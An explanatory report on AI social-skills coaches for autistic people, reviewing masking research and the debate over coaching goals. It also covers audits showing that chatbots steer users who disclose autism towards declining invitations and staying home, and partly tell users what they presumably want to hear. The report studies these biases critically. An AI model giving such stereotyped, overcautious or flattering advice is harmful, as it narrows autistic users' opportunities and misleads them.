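Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that the concept of double empathy is too vague to yield clear predictions and that researchers keep confusing it with other ideas. They warn against applying it in practice until the research is stronger. Their plain-language summary in The Conversation, *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, says that many experiments on double empathy never measure empathy. The story-chain studies are open to this criticism because they measure retelling and rapport. Other studies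 look at only one side of a supposedly mutual problem. *Do you feel me?* acknowledges this limitation, having tested only how accurately people from the general population read the emotions of autistic and non-autistic narrators.

Bollen and van Grunsven (2025) reply in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* that the rival theory, which puts the empathy deficit inside the autistic person, has the same faults. They point to a review that found 31 conceptions of empathy in autism research. They add that common tests treat non-autistic behaviour, such as making eye contact, as a sign of empathy, so an autistic person can score badly just for behaving in an autistic way. They also want autistic people's own accounts to count as evidence. According to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, Milton answers that the double empathy idea came from sociology rather than psychology, and that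 it does need refining.

Defenders of the theory have another reply to evidence that autistic people sometimes misunderstand each other. Bollen and van Grunsven say that autistic people grow up learning the majority's norms and carry them into conversations with other autistic people. *All the workplace is a stage*, a paper on neurodivergent workers, similarly argues that neurotypical norms remain the standard even when no neurotypical person is involved. This may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because defenders can count good communication between autistic people as support and blame bad communication on majority norms. Bollen and van Grunsven are right that critics should hold both theories to the same standard, but weaknesses in one theory do not prove the other.

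Someone can build a coach without settling much of this dispute. According to Bollen and van Grunsven, even Livingston and colleagues accept that non-autistic people have trouble empathizing with autistic people. So a failed conversation doesn't prove that the autistic person spoke badly. But training may still help, just as a phrasebook can help a traveller who shares no language with a shopkeeper, even though the two misunderstand each other equally.

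### Does conforming do harm?

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network says that research has linked hiding autistic traits (masking) to worse mental health and more suicidality in autistic adults. The link with mental health is real, but it comes from research on masking, not on social-skills courses.

Researchers mostly measure masking with the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire, or CAT-Q, in which people report on their own behaviour. The questionnaire has three parts:

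- Compensation means using deliberate techniques to get through social situations. One item reads "I have developed a script to follow in social situations".
- Masking, in the questionnaire's narrower sense, means hiding autistic traits or presenting a non-autistic persona. It includes adjusting one's face or body to look relaxed or interested.
- Assimilation means trying to blend in with other people.

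The main alternative method compares how autistic a person seems to an observer with how autistic they report being, and treats the difference as camouflaging. *Camouflaging and autism* (Arnold, Bitsika and Sharpley, 2026), a conceptual review of 389 studies, reports that results from the two methods agree only weakly.

The review largely confirms that people with high CAT-Q scores have poorer mental health. But the scores correlate only weakly with autistic burnout, a state of lasting exhaustion that autistic people often attribute to masking. The evidence on whether they correlate with stigma is mixed.

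It is also unclear how much the questionnaire has to do with autism. In its original validation study and seven later ones, scores were more closely related to social anxiety than to autistic traits, and only one study found the reverse. In two studies, non-autistic adolescents scored higher on the masking part than autistic adolescents. In one study, scores were more closely related to ADHD traits than to autistic ones. This suggests that people with ADHD may recognize the behaviour too, but it provides little evidence about whether the behaviour harms them.

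The compensation part of the questionnaire is especially hard to use for judging a coach. Arnold and colleagues point out that rehearsing, imitating and copying what works for others are ordinary ways of learning to socialize, which non-autistic children and teenagers also use. Social-skills courses teach them deliberately. Some people who score high on compensation may therefore be learning social skills in the usual way rather than covering up who they are. In the review, Arnold, who is autistic and often camouflages, objects that the questionnaire mixes camouflaging with other things, not that camouflaging is unreal.

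If someone with a high CAT-Q score is depressed, years of pretending not to be autistic may have worn them down. But they may instead rehearse conversations because they were already anxious, or bullying may have caused both the depression and the pretending. Some of the questions also measure social anxiety, so part of the correlation between CAT-Q scores and depression may come from measuring the same distress twice.

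Even if masking causes depression, training may not, because people can learn to mask without taking a course, and a course can teach things that don't require faking. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to training or some other kind of help, then track their mental health for a year or more. The Noora trial was far too short for this. In a longer trial, the CAT-Q total would be a poor measure of harm, because a user who had learned Noora's lessons well might score higher on compensation just from having a script, whether they felt better or worse.

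Autistic people's own accounts show more clearly how training could do harm. *Camouflaging Autism in Pursuit of Friendship and Intimate Relationships* (Ridgway, Cooke and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight qualitative studies of autistic adolescents and adults. Many participants camouflaged to make friends, and most found it exhausting and often ineffective. It could also leave them feeling inauthentic. Ridgway and colleagues argue that training sometimes reinforces people's belief that they need to suppress their own behaviour, and that the new skills then become part of the camouflage. They also acknowledge that camouflaging can bring acceptance and help people make friends.

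This is a believable account of how a well-meant course could hurt someone, but it doesn't show how many people are hurt this way. None of the eight studies specifically measured the friendships that participants gained, and interviews cannot separate the effect of a course from the effect of the rejection that led someone to take it.

The risk probably depends on what a coach teaches. Saying "that sounds rough" takes a few words at a particular moment, while sitting still through every meeting takes constant effort and may take away a movement that keeps stress down. Autistic people report hiding such movements, known as stimming, and signs of sensory overload. The CAT-Q has no questions about either, so a designer could not use a low score to show that a lesson in sitting still was harmless.

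The research also leaves out many autistic people. Most of the studies recruited mainly or only women diagnosed as adults, and they routinely excluded people with an intellectual disability, which about a third of autistic people have. de Marchena and colleagues report that, in two groups followed since childhood, 35% and 46% of the adults took a version of an autism assessment meant for people who do not speak in phrases. Findings about fluent adults who pass as non-autistic may not apply to them.

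The amount of evidence of harm needed to justify stopping a course depends partly on who is taking the risk. An adult may reasonably accept an uncertain risk to improve their chances of getting a job, but accepting that risk for someone else is harder to justify.

### Who may set the goal?

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, introducing its 2021 report, says autistic people should have the final word on what autism services work towards. According to the report, someone who cannot legally consent should still have the chance to agree or refuse. Providers may pursue a goal against a person's wishes when there is a serious reason, such as stopping them from running into traffic, but they must then explain why the goal matters and leave the person as much control as possible.

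Social-skills coaching is easiest to justify when an adult chooses it independently. Koegel's team found that nearly everyone they spoke to wanted to socialize better, and autistic workers have chosen to ask language models for advice on communication. But de Marchena and colleagues report that autistic adults think communication support should build skills in society at large as well as in autistic people. Adults who want help may also not want the programs available. According to Ridgway and colleagues, autistic people who seek social support say that these programs are often ineffective and fail to target their priorities.

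A critic could say that an autistic adult's wish to sound less autistic is a product of prejudice. Milton writes of internalised oppression, in which people come to accept the majority's low opinion of them. Some users probably do have this wish because others have mocked them. But an advocate who dismissed it for that reason would be deciding what an autistic adult ought to want, which the movement objects to when clinicians do it. It would be more respectful to tell the adult about the possible harms, offer other goals and make it easy to stop.

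**A child enrolled by parents.** Parents can consent to training that a child dislikes, or whose purpose the child does not understand. The network's rule about agreement matters most here. An app makes refusal easy to miss. If a child closes it halfway through a session, the parent's weekly report may show only that the child has fallen behind. The app should treat stopping as a possible refusal, and an adult should ask the child about it.

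Much of the argument over ABA is about children, and behaviour analysts have responded to it. According to the Autism Society (2023), an American advocacy group, electric skin shock is rare in modern ABA and every institution but one prohibits it. The Association of Professional Behavior Analysts has said that it violates the profession's ethical principles. A defender quoted in The Transmitter's *Community newsletter* says that ABA is now a diverse set of methods that has improved in response to the autism community, and cites literature co-written with autistic adults. The defender also says it can be "life-changing" for some people.

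The Autistic Self Advocacy Network replies that "new ABA" may be less brutal but is no more acceptable while it still tries to make children seem normal. The network also doubts that the brutality is over. Its *Applied Behavioral Analysis (ABA) Hurts Autistic People* (2026) responds to a New York Times investigation of a large ABA chain. According to the network, the newspaper found that children were deprived of sleep and that staff hit and bit them.

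Both sides can be partly right, since a profession can reject electric shocks while some of its clinics mistreat children. Many practitioners may be kind, but that doesn't settle the dispute about goals. A child praised for making eye contact is still learning to look less autistic, even if nobody punishes the child for looking away. To show that the goal has changed, a behaviour analyst would need to measure something other than how non-autistic the child looks. The Transmitter announced a webinar in which Ari Ne'eman, a co-founder of the network, would discuss ways to assess progress without encouraging autistic people to pass as non-autistic.

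An employee whose employer suggests training may agree to it because refusing looks risky. *All the workplace is a stage* describes neurodivergent people who manage their emotions and behaviour to avoid breaking neurotypical norms, because they fear social penalties or being marked down for poor performance. When the person who suggests the coach also writes the performance review, agreement is weak evidence of what the employee wants.

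Employers can legitimately require a nurse to hand over a patient's details clearly and a receptionist not to insult visitors, but they have a much weaker claim to require small talk. They can also change how the rest of the office behaves, which a jobseeker practising at home cannot do.

Suppose a manager complains about an autistic employee who keeps asking for clearer instructions. De Marchena and colleagues explain that autistic people often consider it polite to check that they have understood, while non-autistic people may hear the same questions as a challenge to authority. A coach could teach the employee to ask fewer questions, which would please the manager but leave the employee knowing less about what to do. Telling the manager why the employee asks would have fewer drawbacks and probably lead to fewer mistakes.

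### What carries over to an AI coach

Critics of applied behaviour analysis (ABA) object to its aim of making autistic people seem non-autistic. The same objection applies to any coach that marks users down for autistic behaviour that hurts nobody, even if its feedback is friendly and it celebrates every correct answer. The complaint about ABA's physical cruelty does not apply to an AI coach, because it cannot withhold food or bite a child.

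Autistic and non-autistic people can misunderstand each other, and this limits every coach that trains only the autistic person, because the coach has to predict how the other person would have taken a reply. A better language model might predict this more accurately, but it would still lack the other person's own account.

The designer chooses the tone of the coach's verdict. Marking a reply "incorrect" puts the whole fault on the user. Telling the user that "some colleagues will think you are changing the subject" gives the same warning without claiming that the colleagues are right. The coach can also tell the user that a reply was fine and that the other person may need an explanation.

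The risk of harm depends on what the coach teaches and how long the user must keep it up. Rehearsing three answers before an interview takes little effort, but following prompts from smart glasses to manage one's reactions all day could take much more, even if each prompt is gentle. Makers should be especially wary of lessons that suppress stimming or hide sensory overload, because the user may need to stim or leave the room.

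Whether an outsider sets the goal depends on the product and on how people obtain it. A user who picks a goal, turns off lessons on eye contact and keeps the scores private has considerable control. The same software gives users much less control if a parent chooses the lessons or a manager receives the scores. General chatbots let the user set the goal, but their answers can still change it. Someone who asks only whether an email is clear may get back a version that is warmer, longer and less like their own writing.

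## What general chatbots advise when a user says they are autistic

A coach built on a general language model inherits that model's defaults, as Noora's "Me too" verdict suggests. Disclosure, or telling a person or chatbot that one is autistic, can change those defaults. People who use a general chatbot decide whether to disclose, but the developer of a coach for autistic users may have already made that choice for them by describing them as autistic in hidden instructions.

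In Carnegie Mellon University's *People With Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* (2024), Andrew Begel, who worked on the 2024 study of autistic workers, raises the possibility that a specialised model would behave better, but doubts that everyone in the autism community would embrace it. A developer who starts from a general model needs to know how its advice changes when a user says they are autistic.

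### How the largest audit worked

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) audited six models to find out whether they gave different advice to autistic users. An audit sends a model many controlled prompts and measures how its answers differ. The researchers took 12 stereotypes from earlier research, including that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, emotionless and uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma with two reasonable answers for each. In the one for introversion, coworkers are going out for drinks after a long day, and a tired user asks whether to decline or join them. In the one for obsessiveness, the user asks whether to suggest a favourite film or try a friend's choice.

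Each of the six models then wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which made 120 per stereotype. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.

A dilemma can reveal a stereotype only if the stereotyped trait affects the advice. To check this, the researchers added a self-description to each prompt, such as "introverted" or "shy" in one version and "extroverted" or "outgoing" in the other. The advice differed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Only the dilemmas about being mean failed the check in most models. Those about being dangerous passed in four models, but three of these were more likely to tell a "dangerous" user to confront somebody and one was less likely.

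The researchers posed every dilemma to each model ten times with a statement such as "I am autistic" and ten times without one. The model had to choose A or B and give a reason. The audit produced about 345,000 answers, including those to the trait prompts.

The autism audit did not test a version in which the user disclosed something unremarkable, such as being left-handed. This is a weakness because models can react to personal details in general. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) found that adding a bland biography lowered GPT-5.2's and Claude Opus 4.5's scores on harmless tasks, and that adding "I have a mental health condition" lowered them further. Such a general reaction is unlikely to explain the largest shifts in the audit, but it might explain some of the small ones.

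### How to read the gap

Wohn and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure with this formula:

gap = |P(disclosed) − P(not disclosed)| ÷ the larger of the two

Each P is the share of answers that recommended a given option. When users said they were autistic, Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining the invitation in 892 of 1,200 answers, which the paper gives as 74.4% (the count gives 74.3%). Without that disclosure, it did so in 186 of 1,200, or 15.5%. Dividing the difference of about 59 percentage points by the larger share gives a gap of 0.79.

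The number can be misleading. Counting "join" instead of "decline" gives a gap of 0.70 for the same answers, because the difference is divided by the larger share, which is now 84.5%. A rise from 1% to 5% would give a gap of 0.80, slightly more than Claude's, but would change the advice for very few users.

The formula also doesn't show whether a share rose or fell. With DeepSeek-V3, disclosing autism lowered the share of answers that recommended a confrontation from 67% to 57%, while describing oneself as dangerous instead of calm raised it from 62% to 69%. The formula gives a positive gap for both, so a reader who saw only the gaps might think the model treated autistic users as dangerous. A developer should ask for the two percentages, which are more informative than the gap.

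### What disclosure changed

Disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations by the paper's count, or 35 by the tables in its appendix. The significance test treats all 1,200 answers as independent, but they come from 120 dilemmas posed ten times each, so some of the smaller shifts may be less certain than they look. The shifts were most widespread for the introverted, obsessive, dangerous and aromantic (uninterested in romance) stereotypes. In these dilemmas, disclosure generally made the models more likely to recommend skipping social drinks, sticking with the familiar, letting an offence pass and staying home instead of going on a date.

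The invitations produced the clearest pattern. These are the shares of answers that advised declining, worked out from the paper's counts:

| Model | No disclosure | "I am autistic" | "I am introverted" or similar | Disclosure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 74% | 56% | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 84% | 50% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 77% | 54% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 74% | 74% | 0.46 |
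| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 61% | 41% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 44% | 75% | 55% | 0.41 |

On average, the models advised declining 2.4 times as often after users disclosed that they were autistic, though Claude pulls that average up. Across all answers, the share that advised declining rose from 35% to 74%. Five of the six models also gave this advice more often to autistic users than to users who called themselves introverted, shy or even antisocial. Those five models would have discouraged an autistic user who likes parties more often than a non-autistic user who said they were shy.

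Some of the other shifts were nearly as large. DeepSeek-V3 recommended the familiar choice in 73% of answers when users said they were autistic and 20% when they didn't. Llama 4 Scout recommended pursuing a romance in 31% of answers with the disclosure and 51% without it.

Disclosing autism sometimes made the advice more assertive. GPT-4o mini became more likely to tell users to push for an unusual idea in a group project (82%, up from 70%) and to ask somebody to stop an annoying habit (80%, up from 71%). Disclosure hardly changed the advice in the dilemmas about intelligence, honesty and meanness.

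Stereotypes seem to explain only part of the effect of disclosure. If they explained all of it, the dilemmas where mentioning a stereotyped trait changed the advice most would also be those where the word "autistic" changed it most. The correlation between the two effects was high for some pairs of model and trait, such as 0.77 for GPT-4o mini on creativity and 0.60 for Gemini on obsessiveness, but the models' averages ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. Wohn and colleagues suggest that other habits contributed, including a general aversion to risk and a tendency to tell users what they presumably want to hear. A developer therefore probably could not fix the problem by banning a list of stereotypes.

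These figures don't show that the advice was wrong. The user in the drinks dilemma is already tired, and some autistic people would find a noisy bar more draining than their colleagues do. Forcing the model to pick A or B also rules out a sensible compromise, such as going for half an hour. But a coach answers this kind of question repeatedly. A user who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about 20 such invitations would have been told to decline about 15 after disclosing that they were autistic, and about three otherwise.

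### What autistic adults thought of the advice

The researchers showed some of these results to 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. The first author, who is also autistic, conducted the interviews. Each participant saw three charts of how disclosure changed the models' choices, then three pairs of full answers, with one answer in each pair written with disclosure and the other without.

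The participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One appreciated it because they did not want a chatbot to push them into something that would burn them out. Another was furious at an answer that discouraged the user from asking somebody out, and feared that such advice could do real damage. A third thought the same kind of answer made some sense. Someone else said of the advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Wohn and colleagues call this the safety-opportunity paradox and note that the same person could welcome caution in one situation and resent it in another.

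Participants also disagreed about the style of the answers written after disclosure. Several liked them because they were more specific and gave the user definite things to do, while others found them clinical. The paper's title comes from a participant who read one especially cold answer and asked whether it was an advice column for Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*. The same participant noticed that some answers praised a neurotypical user for standing out and urged an autistic user to blend in.

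Participants tended to judge the models more kindly after reading the reasons for their recommendations. One had assumed that a recommendation was condescending, then changed their mind because the explanation referred to the autistic person's comfort. This should worry developers a little, because a coach's user normally sees only one answer. The explanation made that answer sound considerate without changing the recommendation or making it less one-sided across thousands of answers.

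Most participants would still disclose autism when asking for advice about other people, and only one said they would not. What they wanted was control over the effect. They suggested:

- a place to enter their own traits and what they are working on, in place of a bare label
- a menu they could fill in themselves, so that the chatbot did not have to infer who they were
- a way to state the aim, such as understanding themselves better or getting by among neurotypical people
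- answers with and without disclosure, side by side
- temporary chats, so that disclosing once would not shape every later answer.

The researchers also suggest a slider between comforting advice and advice that encourages new opportunities, but they note that people who ask for help may not know what kind they want. A long form also has a drawback. Users who describe themselves more precisely may get advice that fits them better, but they must do more work before they get any.

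Eleven participants are too few to show how common each view is, and the researchers chose the examples by hand. Two of the participants had never used a language model. But the interviews show that one default cannot suit everybody, since it did not suit these participants.

### The opposite mistake

The audited models often steered people away from socializing, but autistic people who use ChatGPT describe a chatbot that helps them fit in, sometimes too well. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* draws on 3,984 posts that mention both ChatGPT and autism, published on Reddit, X and Tumblr between January 2023 and September 2025.

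The posts describe benefits besides help with wording. Some users could not start their tasks until they had typed everything into ChatGPT and asked it to set priorities. One person, overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, typed a few words and got help immediately. Others took repetitive worries to the chatbot to avoid wearing out the people they love, and liked not having to mask with it. A few recognized their own way of thinking in its literal answers.

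Translation between autistic and non-autistic styles was useful in both directions. One user wanted to tell a colleague that they had asked three times in a week and that the people depending on the work were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a neutral message asking the colleague to take the lead on fixing the problem. The colleague probably took this better than they would have taken the original, and the user did not have to work out the office phrasing alone.

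The same service can turn into automated masking, in which the chatbot hides the user's autistic traits. One user who came to rely on ChatGPT for every email concluded, "It wasn't me interacting with people". Each good response made this worse by seeming to confirm that the user's own voice was inadequate. Other posts warned that ChatGPT agrees too readily, for instance when somebody asks it to confirm a suspected diagnosis. Some people had stopped using it because of its effects on the environment or on creative workers.

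The paper cannot show how often any of this happens. It drew on people who had chosen to post about both subjects, and it grouped their statements into themes without counting how many users were better or worse off. It suggests that heavy reliance may weaken users' skills, but it did not test them. The accounts do show that a tool can answer every request well and still leave someone feeling that other people don't really know them.

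A coach can therefore fail an autistic user by pushing conformity or by steering them away from social life, and one model can do both. When users disclosed autism, Claude 3.5 Haiku more often advised them to decline invitations. It also became less likely to recommend telling a personal story that might seem weird, doing so 32% of the time instead of 48%.

Guarding against only one of these errors can encourage the other. If a developer penalizes every suggestion to act more neurotypical, the coach could end up recommending that users stay at home, where they don't have to mask. Rewarding social contact instead could produce a coach that tells an exhausted user to go to every party and supplies a script. The coach's advice has to depend on what the user wants from the evening, which can't be inferred from the fact that they are autistic.

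### How models judge and portray autistic people

A model's defaults also affect how it scores replies. *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of 300 two-line conversations in which one speaker is literal or blunt, as many autistic people are. ChatGPT drafted the conversations, and a board of autistic advisers revised them. In one, the first speaker says "His words cut like a knife" and the second asks whether anyone is bleeding. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether either speaker, or both, needed to communicate better.

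GPT-4o regularly faulted the literal or blunt speaker, with labels such as "tactless" and "lacking empathy", and rarely faulted the other speaker. Some of this criticism was fair. In another conversation, one person is thinking of taking up photography, and the other replies that their painting phase didn't last and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. A coach could reasonably warn that this reply may hurt. But the speaker who used the knife metaphor could also have spoken more plainly, and a judge that almost never points this out is applying the majority's standard.

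When the prompt mentioned autism or neurodiversity, GPT-4o more often judged that neither speaker needed to improve. It still criticized the autistic style in many cases, sometimes on the grounds that a neurodivergent listener might find the reply insensitive. A developer who adds "the user is autistic" to a coach's instructions could therefore get fairer scores but also more restrictive advice, such as staying at home.

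In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) studied how a model imagines autistic people interacting with others. GPT-4o mini played four students who had an afternoon to agree on the topic and format of a group assignment. The researchers ran the simulation 120 times. In each run they described one student as autistic, and the other students knew this. Each student was the autistic one in 30 runs. The researchers questioned the characters after every conversation.

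The non-autistic characters reported difficulties 58% of the time when their partner was autistic and 43% when the partner was not. In 77% of cases, they said they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism. The autistic characters seemed content with this, rating their treatment 9.2 out of 10. They blamed difficulties on their partner not being autistic 76% of the time, while the non-autistic characters blamed their partner's autism 35% of the time.

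In the written answers, the non-autistic students were patient, checked on the autistic student's progress and broke down complex ideas. The autistic student was easily overwhelmed, needed this help and was grateful for it. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents autistic people as socially dependent.

The researchers' questions may have exaggerated the pattern, because a model asked how a classmate's autism affected a conversation will usually name some effect. The characters' answers are also fiction, so they do not show how the model would treat a real user. Many autistic people do ask for some of this help, such as clear and explicit communication, but the help mostly goes from others to the autistic person. A coach that makes the same assumption about its users might over-explain, or overlook that they may be the ones helping someone else in the group. The researchers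 suggest that after a misunderstanding a tool should offer help to both people, by asking the sender whether they want to rephrase and the receiver whether they want help with a clarifying question.

Telling a model to write in an autistic style seems to be an unreliable way to avoid these problems, at least with small open models. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, had such models rewrite Reddit sentences as if an autistic person were addressing other autistic people, and again as if a neurotypical person were addressing other neurotypical people. Most of the models produced nearly the same text for both. The autistic versions kept slightly less of the original wording but preserved the meaning about equally well. One model often returned a heading with nothing after it when asked for the autistic version.

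The evidence that models get basic facts about autism wrong is weaker. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini gave wrong answers to 44.8% of statements about autism, compared with 36.2% for 178 adults in Spain. But the paper does not name the exact model versions, and it compares the share of people who agreed with a statement to a percentage of agreement that each model gave. Its results for individual statements also imply a human error rate of about 24%, not 36%. These problems make the comparison too unreliable to guide a choice of model.

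### No rerun on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit by Wohn and colleagues on models released in 2026. Its six models date from 2024 and 2025, and several were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. The simulations used only GPT-4o mini, and the study of scoring used only GPT-4o. Newer models may have kept these tendencies, lost them or replaced them with others.

The closest recent studies address different questions. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on requests for help with masking, not on whether to accept an invitation. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on 19 descriptions of people, most of whom had a mental health or developmental condition, including one with autism. The study varied who was asking but had no versions that omitted the condition.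 Overall, many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave patients and caregivers simpler, more hedged advice. A coach might likewise answer a therapist more frankly than an autistic user, though the overall result does not show that this happens with autism in particular.

Even a new audit would eventually go out of date. Flathers and colleagues could tie only five of their 41 models to a dated version. They accessed the rest through names that, in some cases, let the company change the underlying model without notice. A coach built on such a model could give balanced advice about invitations at launch, then start telling autistic users to stay at home after an update that the coach's developer didn't know about.

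## Workplace etiquette across jobs, cultures and dialects

To teach someone to fit in at work, a coach needs some idea of which workplace they are joining, because non-autistic people do not share a single set of manners. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey that asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate they found 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. The researcher Kimmo Eriksson says in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) that norms varied more between situations than between cultures. People everywhere disapprove of listening to music on headphones at a funeral but accept it in the street. Knowing a user's country is therefore less helpful to a coach than knowing what is happening and who is present.

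### Saying no to a manager

Suppose a manager asks an employee to cover tomorrow's shift for a sick colleague, and the employee wants to refuse.

One version of this scene appears in *Exercise 2*, a Japanese lesson from CARLA, a language centre at the University of Minnesota. The employee has just started part-time at a family restaurant, the boss is the elderly owner, and the employee has a date tomorrow. CARLA explains that it is usually polite to give a reason outside one's control, and that a generic reason is often enough. A white lie is often acceptable too, because people tend to keep private matters out of work, though a close friend may prefer honesty.

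*Indirectness in Request Refusals* (Yasui, 2005) compared written refusals by Japanese and American participants and found that both groups used similar strategies about equally often. The Japanese participants put more of these strategies into each refusal, while the Americans were more inclined to agree or move towards helping. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Japanese people are indirect and Americans are blunt. Refusal styles also vary within East Asia. *Politeness Strategies of Refusals in Japanese and Chinese* (Meng) found differences between Japanese and Chinese office workers who were turning down requests such as overtime. Both studies asked people to write what they would say, which may differ from what they say to a real boss.

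Suppose the employee is a hospital nurse who has been awake all night and believes that working tomorrow would put patients at risk. A vague excuse would hide what the manager most needs to know. In *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality tells staff who fear harm to a patient to voice the concern at least twice, then take it up the chain of command. Its *Tool: Advocacy and Assertion* tells them to speak up for the patient even if this means questioning authority. The agency did not write these rules for arguments about rotas, and it reserves the two-challenge rule for serious risks. A well-rested nurse who wants to decline a shift because of a date could follow ordinary etiquette.

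A factory may have other customs. *Expletives as solidarity signals in FTAs on the factory floor* (Daly, Holmes and colleagues, 2004) drew on 35 hours of recorded talk in one factory team. According to University of Canterbury's *Expletives* (2025), workers swore when they complained to each other, and within the team swearing was a form of politeness. One man swore to the colleague who planned the shifts about being stuck on the same production line. The team expressed complaints and refusals very differently to outsiders. A regular might therefore swear while turning down the extra shift without offending anyone, but a new starter who copied the wording could misjudge it badly.

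A coach that sees only the words of a refusal cannot tell which of these workplaces they came from. It might teach the nurse to make a tactful excuse, or mark the factory worker down for a remark that colleagues would take as friendly.

### What autistic workers and a job coach made of the advice

Autistic workers often learn such expectations by breaking them. Eight of the 11 participants in Jang and colleagues' *It's the only thing I can trust* complained about unwritten rules of communication, many of which they had learned that way. The study used GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of how good current models are, but it still documents how users and professionals can disagree about the same advice.

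The participants took their own questions about work to two chatbots, Paprika and Pepper, and had two conversations of up to ten minutes with each. Paprika was GPT-4. Pepper was a graduate student with three years' work experience, who had consulted a practitioner about supporting a neurodivergent colleague. The participants believed both were automated until the researchers told them otherwise at the end.

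Nine of the 11 participants preferred Paprika. On a seven-point scale, they rated Paprika 5.75 for helpfulness and Pepper 4.2. For how well each understood them, they gave Paprika 6.05 and Pepper 4.75. Paprika's replies were at first longer and somewhat faster, but the preference persisted after the researchers adjusted length and speed for the last five participants. Most participants praised Paprika's clear layout. Pepper tended to ask follow-up questions, which seven people found off-putting, while Paprika assumed the missing details and answered immediately.

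*NeuroBridge* later summarized this as a preference for language models over human colleagues. That overstates the result, because Pepper was a stranger posing as a chatbot and knew no more about the participant's office than GPT-4 did.

A counselor and job coach who ran a training program for autistic students then read the transcripts. She often found Paprika's advice similar to her own, and she called its suggestion to document a conflict with a supervisor "perfect". She objected mostly to what would happen when somebody followed the advice. The advice to "be approachable" didn't include specific steps. The advice on asking a supervisor for adjustments left the worker without a plan if the supervisor refused. Paprika also told a veterinary assistant to make the patient's well-being the top priority in a confrontation, which the job coach thought could push the assistant to overexert herself.

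She criticized some advice for assuming neurotypical habits, such as making eye contact. But she also worried about telling people to embrace their unique qualities, because many of her clients had got into trouble for being themselves.

The participants were instead judging the experience of asking. They could get a clear answer in private without a supervisor concluding that they needed hand-holding. Many had no good alternative. Five said they had nobody to rely on for help with communication at work, and four reported that their employers had ignored or refused their requests for support.

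The study did not test the advice at work, so it cannot show who was right. The participants knew best whether they could use an answer. The job coach had more experience of what happens when people follow such advice, but she was only one professional, and her job involves helping people meet employers' expectations. Jang and colleagues conclude that whoever decides which answers count as good also decides whose interests come first.

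Curry, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers*, interviewed 11 relatives and support professionals of people with autism or intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD). They found that expectations typically became explicit only after a worker had acted on a guess. The interviewees wanted discreet cues in the moment and tools that turn unclear feedback into something a worker can act on. These are supporters' ideas, and workers themselves might find a device that corrects them mid-shift less appealing.

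### How well models know manners outside the West

A language model may be a good guide to American manners. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) cites a study in which models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants did. The researchers then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating of every scenario in each of the 90 societies surveyed.

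On average, the models predicted differences between societies that were less than half their real size. They were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between predictions and survey results averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviours such as talking, which matter more for a workplace coach. Prompting in the local language helped only a little.

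When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But the answers were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. A coach with no information about the user's workplace may therefore default to what a model predicts Americans would say. The survey is also a limited guide to offices, since most respondents were students.

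An older test suggests that stating the relevant social rule in the prompt partly solves the problem. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) gave models 2,633 short scenes based on etiquette in 75 countries and asked whether somebody's behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In one scene, a dinner guest in Egypt finishes everything on the plate, although leaving a little would show appreciation. The best models answered 51% to 56% of the questions correctly when the prompt named only the country. When it stated the rule, GPT-4 reached 87.6% and the next best model 81.8%, though GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had helped to write the scenes. Two graduate students who saw the rule got 95.6% of a sample right.

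This suggests that developers should write the workplace's actual rules into the coach's instructions instead of just naming a country. Doing so also helps avoid caricature. Rao and colleagues took their rules from an Australian educational resource that describes each country's dominant customs, and they acknowledge that manners differ by region and class.

A model built for a particular country is not necessarily better at that country's etiquette. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested several models, including some made for India, on 71 of the NormAd questions. When told only the country, the Indian models averaged 38.6% on Indian etiquette and 49.1% on American etiquette, where guessing would score 33%.

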